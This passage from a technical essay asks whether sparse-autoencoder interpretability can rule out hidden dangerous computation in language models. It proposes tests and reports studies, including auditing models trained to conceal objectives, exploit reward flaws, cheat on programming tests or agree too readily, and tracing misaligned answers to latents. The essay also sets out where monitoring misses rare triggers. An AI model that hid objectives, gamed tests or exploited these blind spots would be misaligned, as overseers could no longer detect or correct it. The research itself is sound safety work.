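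Rarity cannot explain why the dictionaries missed this information, because subject-verb agreement is very common in English. If it is an ordinary feature, about a dozen dictionaries in successive layers all failed to learn it. The researchers suspect that it is instead an intermediate step, spread over several layers and not complete until around layer 18. They describe their results as preliminary, and were puzzled that the restored latents recovered more of the score when the error was set to zero than when it was averaged, since setting it to zero should have been more disruptive.

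Cui, Shen and Yang found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (June 2026) that behaviour suppressed through known latents can return through the reconstruction error.

### What each position can make of this

The evidence most helps those who think the remainder defeats completeness claims. In at least one case, the error held information that the model used, so they no longer have to argue only from what it might contain. But none of these studies could have found the rare mechanism that worries them most. A feature active on one token in a million would be expected to occur about 0.25 times in the 247,000 vectors that Engels and colleagues analysed, so the sample probably did not contain it.

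The information in that case was about grammar, which gives some support to the view that the remainder is routine. The linear error that does not shrink with width may also be the same sort of dense, widely used activity that produces dense latents, and Engels and colleagues suggest giving dictionaries a separate channel for it. But the evidence that such signals are routine comes from a taxonomy of latents, and no one has classified the contents of the error in the same way.

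The view that the remainder comes from the dictionary is strongest if the dictionary introduces most of the nonlinear error. In the million-latent dictionary from the table, more than half of the unexplained variance would then be a distorted version of features already in the inventory. The inventory would be more complete than its error suggests. It would also be less accurate, because the strengths of its latents would be wrong, which could mislead someone monitoring those values even though the listed features were right.

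People who want only a useful inventory can often work around the reconstruction error. A linear probe reads the original activity, so the error does not affect it. An attribution graph shows how much influence passes through error nodes, so an investigator can judge how far to trust it for a particular answer. The error is harder to work around when the purpose is control. A latent for a dangerous behaviour may be a good way to detect it, but switching the latent off does not guarantee that the behaviour has gone.

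## Tests that could tell structural signals from hidden computation

The unexplained latents may carry routine signals, hide computation that matters for safety, or come mostly from the way the dictionary was trained. The table lists the results to expect from six tests under each reading. The latents could also be a mixture, so the same test may support different readings for different latents.

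| Test | Part of the remainder tested | Routine structural signals | Hidden dangerous computation | Product of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect a random sample | Unlabelled latents | Inspectors find routine functions | Some latents contribute to harmful behaviour | Many latents have no consistent function |
| Remove only the remainder | Both | Predictions get worse, but harmful behaviour changes no more than in controls | Harmful behaviour changes more than in controls | Little changes beyond the controls |
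| Audit a model with a planted objective | Both | The objective appears in labelled latents | It appears in unlabelled latents or the error | Its location varies between dictionaries |
| Trace bad behaviour back to latents | Unlabelled latents, and the error if the method includes it | Labelled latents account for most of it | Unlabelled latents or the error account for much of it | Different dictionaries credit different latents |
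| Compare independent dictionaries | Unlabelled latents and missing features | The same latents recur | Common ones recur, but every dictionary may miss rare ones | Latents do not recur |
| Widen the dictionary | Both | The remainder becomes latents with routine labels | It becomes latents with worrying labels, or stays unexplained | Latents keep changing with width |

### Inspecting a random sample

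A dictionary of 16,384 latents for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers gives 425,984 latents in all. Suppose 10% of them, about 42,600, are unlabelled. Inspectors draw 3,000 of these at random, study when each is active and what happens when they switch it off, and find no dangerous ones.

If a fraction θ of the unlabelled latents were dangerous, the chance of drawing none in *n* tries would be about (1 − θ)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when θ is about 3/*n*. If 3,000 inspections find no dangerous latents, the inspectors can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the unlabelled latents, or about 43, are dangerous.

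Ruling out even a single dangerous latent takes far more work. If there is exactly one, the chance that a random sample misses it equals the share of unlabelled latents left uninspected. To reduce that chance to 5%, inspectors would have to study 95% of the unlabelled latents, or about 40,500.

Both figures assume that inspectors always recognise a dangerous latent. If they recognise one only with probability *r*, the limit becomes

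$$\theta \lesssim \frac{3}{n\,r}$$

The 3,000 inspections are consistent with up to about 85 dangerous latents if *r* is 0.5, and up to about 430 if *r* is 0.1. If inspectors cannot recognise dangerous latents at all, *r* is zero, and even inspecting every latent would set no upper limit on how many exist.

There is good reason to think *r* is well below 1. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a latent in an OpenAI model that strongly pushes the model towards misaligned answers. GPT-5 described the passages that most activate this latent as long-form political argument about policy, government and ideology. An inspector who relied on those passages would probably have judged the latent harmless. The model produced aggressive and violent rhetoric only when the researchers increased the latent's activity.

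Inspectors could estimate *r* by having a colleague slip latents with known harmful effects into the sample, much as Jedryszek and Crook tested their judge on latents they already understood. The estimate would be too high if, as seems likely, unknown dangers are harder to recognise than known ones.

The sample is more useful for detecting a mechanism that uses many latents. If a mechanism used 41 of the unlabelled latents, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But that latent might look harmless on its own. Inspectors also can't randomly sample reconstruction error, because it has no separate units to draw.

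### Removing only the remainder

A more direct test is to take the remainder out of the model and see whether dangerous behaviour changes. A dictionary splits each activity vector into four parts:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_{i \in \text{labelled}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{i \in \text{unlabelled}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e}$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the activation of latent *i*, **d**ᵢ is the direction it writes and **e** is the reconstruction error. Researchers can replace the third part (the unlabelled latents), the fourth part (the error) or both with their averages, keep the other parts unchanged, and run the rest of the model. Replacing each one separately shows which of them matters.

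The test needs controls because removing anything large tends to damage a model. A suitable control for the unlabelled latents is a set of labelled latents that are active about as often and account for about as much of the variance. The control for the error is an artificial vector of the same length with a realistic spread, as in Lee and Heimersheim's work on GPT-2. The researchers would run every version on ordinary prompts and on prompts that tend to produce harmful behaviour.

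Suppose a model deceives the user in 40% of its answers to a set of test prompts. Removing the unlabelled latents reduces this to 15%, while removing the matched labelled latents reduces it to 35%. Both removals raise the prediction loss by 0.05, so the loss does not distinguish them. The 20-point gap in the deception rate, however, suggests that the unlabelled latents contribute to the deception.

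No published study seems to have done all of this. Sun and colleagues used a similar design, removing nullspace latents and comparing the effect with that of removing 50 random latents. But they measured the model's uncertainty about the next token, which provides little evidence about safety.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) gives evidence that behaviour should be measured separately from reconstruction. It compares six dictionaries at one site in Gemma 3 1B on three simple tasks, including subject-verb agreement. One measure was how often the summed effects of separate latents had the wrong sign compared with their joint effect on the model's behaviour. The rank correlation between this error rate and the fraction of variance unexplained was between −0.11 and −0.01, so dictionaries with better reconstruction did not make fewer sign errors.

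The same study found that latents' effects do not simply add up. In a steering experiment on exam questions, summing the individual effects left a residual of 0.64, and including interactions between pairs reduced it to 0.39. Switching off unlabelled latents one at a time could therefore miss an effect that appears only when several are off, so researchers would also need to switch them off in groups.

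If removing unexplained latents doesn't change the model's behaviour, that is weak evidence of safety, because other parts of the model may compensate and the prompts may not trigger a rare mechanism. Removing latents can also change behaviour just by disrupting later layers with unfamiliar activity.

Copying the unlabelled latents from one run into another helps with this second problem. If a model that is behaving well starts to deceive when it receives those latents from a deceptive run, they probably carry something specific to deception. The AI Safety Camp project did this for grammar, but nobody has published such a test for a dangerous behaviour.

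### Auditing models with a planted objective

Nobody knows whether an ordinary model has a hidden mechanism to find. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a hidden objective and then checking where that objective appears in the dictionary.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it. This is encouraging for auditing in general, but it does not show how much of the objective the dictionary's labelled latents captured, because teams only had to identify the objective to succeed.

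Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench* (2026). They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of cheating on impossible programming tests. They combined two methods of instilling each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses about the behaviour.

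With ordinary conversation alone, Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. A dictionary gave little benefit on any type of target. Its clearest success was on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where it raised successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but three other tools reached 14 or 15.

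In some runs, the investigator failed even though the labels were adequate. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the dictionary showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator, Haiku, asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. Such failures are evidence about the investigator, not about whether the model has hidden computation.

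AuditBench also could not have revealed much about the remainder. Its dictionary tool listed the 50 most active latents on each token and discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme, treating them as probable noise. If latents that nobody could describe carried an objective, this filter may have removed it. The tool also did not report reconstruction error.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained a shared dictionary on four models and used it to reconstruct the activity of a fifth. They then trained a second dictionary on what the first failed to reconstruct. To test the method, they planted three objectives in versions of Mistral and Qwen: promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

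The researchers ranked latents by how much more active they were on answers that showed the planted objective than on control answers. In all six runs, a latent for that objective ranked first in the dictionary trained on the leftovers. In an ordinary dictionary trained on the altered Mistral model, the highest such latent ranked 12th.

Wu and Che then suppressed six of the leftover directions while the model wrote its answers. The share of answers that showed the planted objective fell from 100% to 0%. The control answers never mentioned the objective before or after the suppression, so this control could not reveal general damage. Wu and Che warn that such interventions can make answers generic and treat the result as diagnostic.

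These findings show that a hidden objective can sit in the part of a model's activity that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, and that this part can drive behaviour. They do not show that the same would happen with a model's own dictionary. The shared dictionary was trained without the target model, and it left 59% of the variance unexplained in Mistral and 73% in Qwen. The researchers also fitted it to the altered models on neutral text only, so it was likely to miss anything newly planted. The ordinary dictionary did have a latent for the objective, though that latent did not rank at the top.

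The ranking also depended on answers that showed the objective. An auditor who did not know what to look for would have had no such answers to compare, so the method only located an objective that was already known.

A planted objective is a useful test only if the model has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller Qwen models that came with AuditBench. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. If an audit finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the behaviour is weak or absent, not that the dictionary missed it.

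Even a well-planted objective may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant an objective changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a dangerous tendency that emerged in ordinary training might be more diffuse. A dictionary that fails this test is therefore unlikely to detect a real danger, but passing is weaker evidence that it would.

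### Tracing bad behaviour back to latents

After a model misbehaves, researchers can work backwards from the behaviour to look for the latents that contributed to it. This method does not require labels, so it can pick out an unlabelled latent as easily as a labelled one.

OpenAI's version starts with a prompt that sometimes leads to a bad answer and sometimes to a good one. To find out whether a latent contributed to the bad answer, one could set the activity along its direction to an average value and see whether the answer became less likely. Doing this for each of about 2 million latents would be too slow. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore estimate the effect from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss on the answer changes as the activity changes:

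$$\delta_i = -(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here **g** is the gradient and **x̄** is the average activity over many prompts. If the activity is 5 units above average along a latent's direction, and each unit lowers the loss by 0.02, the estimated score is 0.1, meaning that resetting that direction should raise the loss by about 0.1. The researchers average this score over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the score for the good answer, and average the difference over many pairs of answers.

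One test of the method used 35 pairs of answers and a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. Another used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. Each test used steering to check the 100 highest-scoring latents. More of these changed the behaviour than of the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one.

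The same latent ranked first in both cases. The passages that activated it most looked like political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. A label based only on the text would have been accurate but would have missed why the latent mattered. The structural reading of the remainder relies partly on such labels, so it may miss important effects in the same way.

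Latent attribution has no separate entry for reconstruction error. It also uses the whole activity vector, so a latent can get a high score when it is inactive, if the error happens to lie along its direction. A version better suited to measuring the remainder would use the latents' own activations and include the error:

$$\mathbf{g}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}) = \sum_{i \in \text{labelled}} (f_i-\bar{f}_i)(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \sum_{i \in \text{unlabelled}} (f_i-\bar{f}_i)(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{g}\cdot(\mathbf{e}-\bar{\mathbf{e}})$$

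The bars again mark averages. If the three terms came to 55%, 15% and 30% of the total for a harmful answer, the inventory would account for a little over half of this layer's estimated contribution. Comparing these shares with those for harmless answers would show whether the remainder matters more when the answer is harmful. The gradient is reliable only for small changes, so the researchers would have to check the result by removing each part.

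Misaligned behaviour can persist after researchers remove the latents they recognise. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), training on bad medical advice made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B broadly misaligned. The researcher took the 200 latents most closely aligned with the change in each model's activity and chose ten with labels such as sarcasm, manipulation or fictional villains. Removing those ten from a single layer greatly reduced the rate of misaligned answers, but not to zero.

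The rest of the misalignment could have come from the other 190 latents, the reconstruction error or other layers. The choice of ten relied heavily on labels, so it favoured latents that were easy to describe. Removing the unlabelled latents among the 190, and then the reconstruction error, would test whether these unexplained parts contributed.

The study also found that dictionaries trained only on general text yielded substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment than those trained on chat data, although the researcher describes this as an initial result. If it holds, an auditor who finds that the error accounts for much of a behaviour should first try a dictionary trained on more suitable text.

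Attribution works only on observed behaviour. It can show that the remainder was involved in a particular failure, but it can't be used to search for a mechanism that has never been active.

### Estimating what every dictionary has missed

Ecologists have a way to estimate the size of a population they cannot count. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, they catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second sample. If many of the second sample have tags, the population is probably small. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the samples and *m* is the number of animals in both, the simplest estimate is

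$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Two independently trained dictionaries could serve as the two samples. The two Pythia dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared had 32,768 latents each and shared 42% of them, or about 13,760, so the formula gives about 78,000 features in total. For the two Llama 3 8B dictionaries, which had 131,072 latents each and shared 30%, it gives about 437,000.

Paulo and Belrose's other results show that the first estimate is too low if each latent counts as a feature. In each of nine Pythia dictionaries, 35% of the latents had no match elsewhere. Together, these unmatched latents number about 103,000, more than the estimated total of 78,000.

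The estimate is too low because it assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. Suppose a dictionary finds each of the model's 1,000 common features 90% of the time and each of its 10,000 rare features 2% of the time.

| | True number | Found by each dictionary | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common features | 1,000 | 900 | 810 |
| Rare features | 10,000 | 200 | 4 |
| Total | 11,000 | 1,100 | 814 |

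The estimate is 1,100 × 1,100 / 814, or about 1,490, but the true number is 11,000. Nearly all of the overlap comes from common features, which makes the two dictionaries appear to have found most of the features. The estimate also excludes features that no dictionary can find, because they appear in neither sample.

Peng and colleagues' theory implies an even worse case, in which two dictionaries of the same size learn the same common features and miss the same rare ones. The estimate would then equal the number of latents in one dictionary, as if no features were missing.

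Training the dictionaries on different collections of text should help, because a feature that is rare in one may be common in another. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on five kinds of text, any two shared between 26% and 59% of their features. But all the dictionaries would still miss a feature that is rare in every collection, as a secret trigger might be.

A more modest approach is to estimate only how many new features the next sample would contain. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) study such an estimator in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* and give confidence intervals for it. In its simplest form, it divides the number of features seen exactly once by the number of samples. For the nine Pythia dictionaries, this is 103,000 / 9, so a tenth dictionary should contain about 11,500 latents that the first nine lack. This doesn't estimate the total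 number of features, but it is a useful check on a claim of completeness because the figure should be close to zero for a complete inventory.

These calculations all treat each unmatched latent as a separate feature. Some may instead be arbitrary directions within a subspace that every dictionary covers, which would make the estimated number of missing features too high. Rare features push the estimate down, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The method also can't show whether any missing feature is dangerous.

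Recurrence is still useful for deciding which unlabelled latents to study. A latent that appears in many independently trained dictionaries probably reflects something in the model, while one that appears in only one is more likely to be a product of that dictionary's training. But Paulo and Belrose found that the least active latents are also the least likely to recur, so ignoring every latent that fails to recur would discard many of the rare ones.

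### Widening the dictionary

If the remainder consists of ordinary features that a dictionary was too small to include, a wider dictionary should represent them with labelled latents. Researchers could test this by recording which latents are active on the same text in dictionaries of increasing width, then checking whether labelled latents in the wider dictionaries replace unlabelled latents and error in the narrower ones. The label test and its pass mark have to be the same at every width.

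Results so far suggest that widening a dictionary removes only part of its reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues estimated that some error, much of it nonlinear, would remain at any width in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of analysis to 844 *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They found that the benefit of extra width varies between layers, and that the shape of each layer's activity helps predict this benefit.

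One aspect of shape is the number of independent ways activity can vary around a given point. Suppose a dictionary represents a smooth surface by placing latents at regular intervals along it. Halving the distance between latents cuts the squared error to about a quarter. This takes twice as many latents on a curve, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many on a ten-dimensional surface. With many dimensions, the error may fall so slowly that it seems to have stopped falling.

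Curvature also matters, because straight directions fit a curved surface imperfectly. Zaher and colleagues trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces to separate the effect of curvature from that of the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions determined how fast error fell as dictionaries got wider, and curvature determined how much error was left at the largest width. At the six Gemma layers with enough widths to estimate a lower limit on the error, the limits followed the same pattern. Most layers had only two widths in common, which is too few to tell a true limit from a slow decline.

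Error that remains in a wide dictionary is hard to interpret. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives two reasons why dictionaries may miss important structure. There may be an extraordinary number of very rare features, or dictionaries may make wrong assumptions about how models represent things. That many rare features would be a serious problem for enumerative safety, but wrong assumptions might be harmless if the missed structure is something like the days of the week arranged in a circle.

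Widening the dictionary can seem to explain an unlabelled latent when it may have only split it into, say, 50 rarer ones with better label scores. Training dense latents away can mislead in the same way. One check is to give a judge the labels of the 50 new latents and ask it to predict when the original latent was active. If it can't, the new labels have not explained the original latent.

A dictionary of any practical width will probably miss very rare features, so widening it is a better test of whether the common part of the remainder is routine than of whether the rare part is safe.

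### What current certificates cover

The certificate in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) is a mathematical guarantee for sparse autoencoders. It covers average prediction, not the contents of the remainder, so it does not solve this problem.

They replace the activity at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, allowing only latents that were active on an earlier sample of text. They then measure the loss of this altered model and use it to set an upper limit on the average loss of the original:

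$$R(M) \le \hat{R}(h) + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\,\hat{\eta} + \text{sampling terms}$$

The first term on the right is the altered model's measured loss. The second is the average difference in loss caused by the reconstruction. The third accounts for passages that need latents missing from the earlier sample. Here η̂ is the share of such passages and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The sampling terms shrink as the researchers test more text.

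For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the first three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits. With 10,000 passages, the sampling terms add about 0.75, giving a limit of 7.92 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if its limit is below 16.97 bits, the value for guessing evenly among all possible tokens.

This is a weak requirement, since the certificate at layer 30 passed comfortably even though the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's only 67% of the time. Llama's measured loss was about 5.3 bits, so a model could also stay within a limit of 7.92 by making its usual predictions on four fifths of the text and the worst possible ones on the rest. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the first three terms alone exceed 16.97, so no amount of extra text could make the certificates for those dictionaries informative.

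Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that their certificate does not cover whether people can understand the latents or whether the latents play the causal role their labels suggest. They also note that measuring the original model's loss directly gives a tighter limit. They go through the dictionary to check that the reconstruction preserves enough of the model's predictive behaviour.

The guarantee applies to text like the sample, which was 32-token passages from a large web collection. A trigger that needs a longer conversation could not appear in that sample. A rare trigger could appear but would barely affect the average, so the guarantee could hold for a dictionary that misses the mechanism entirely.
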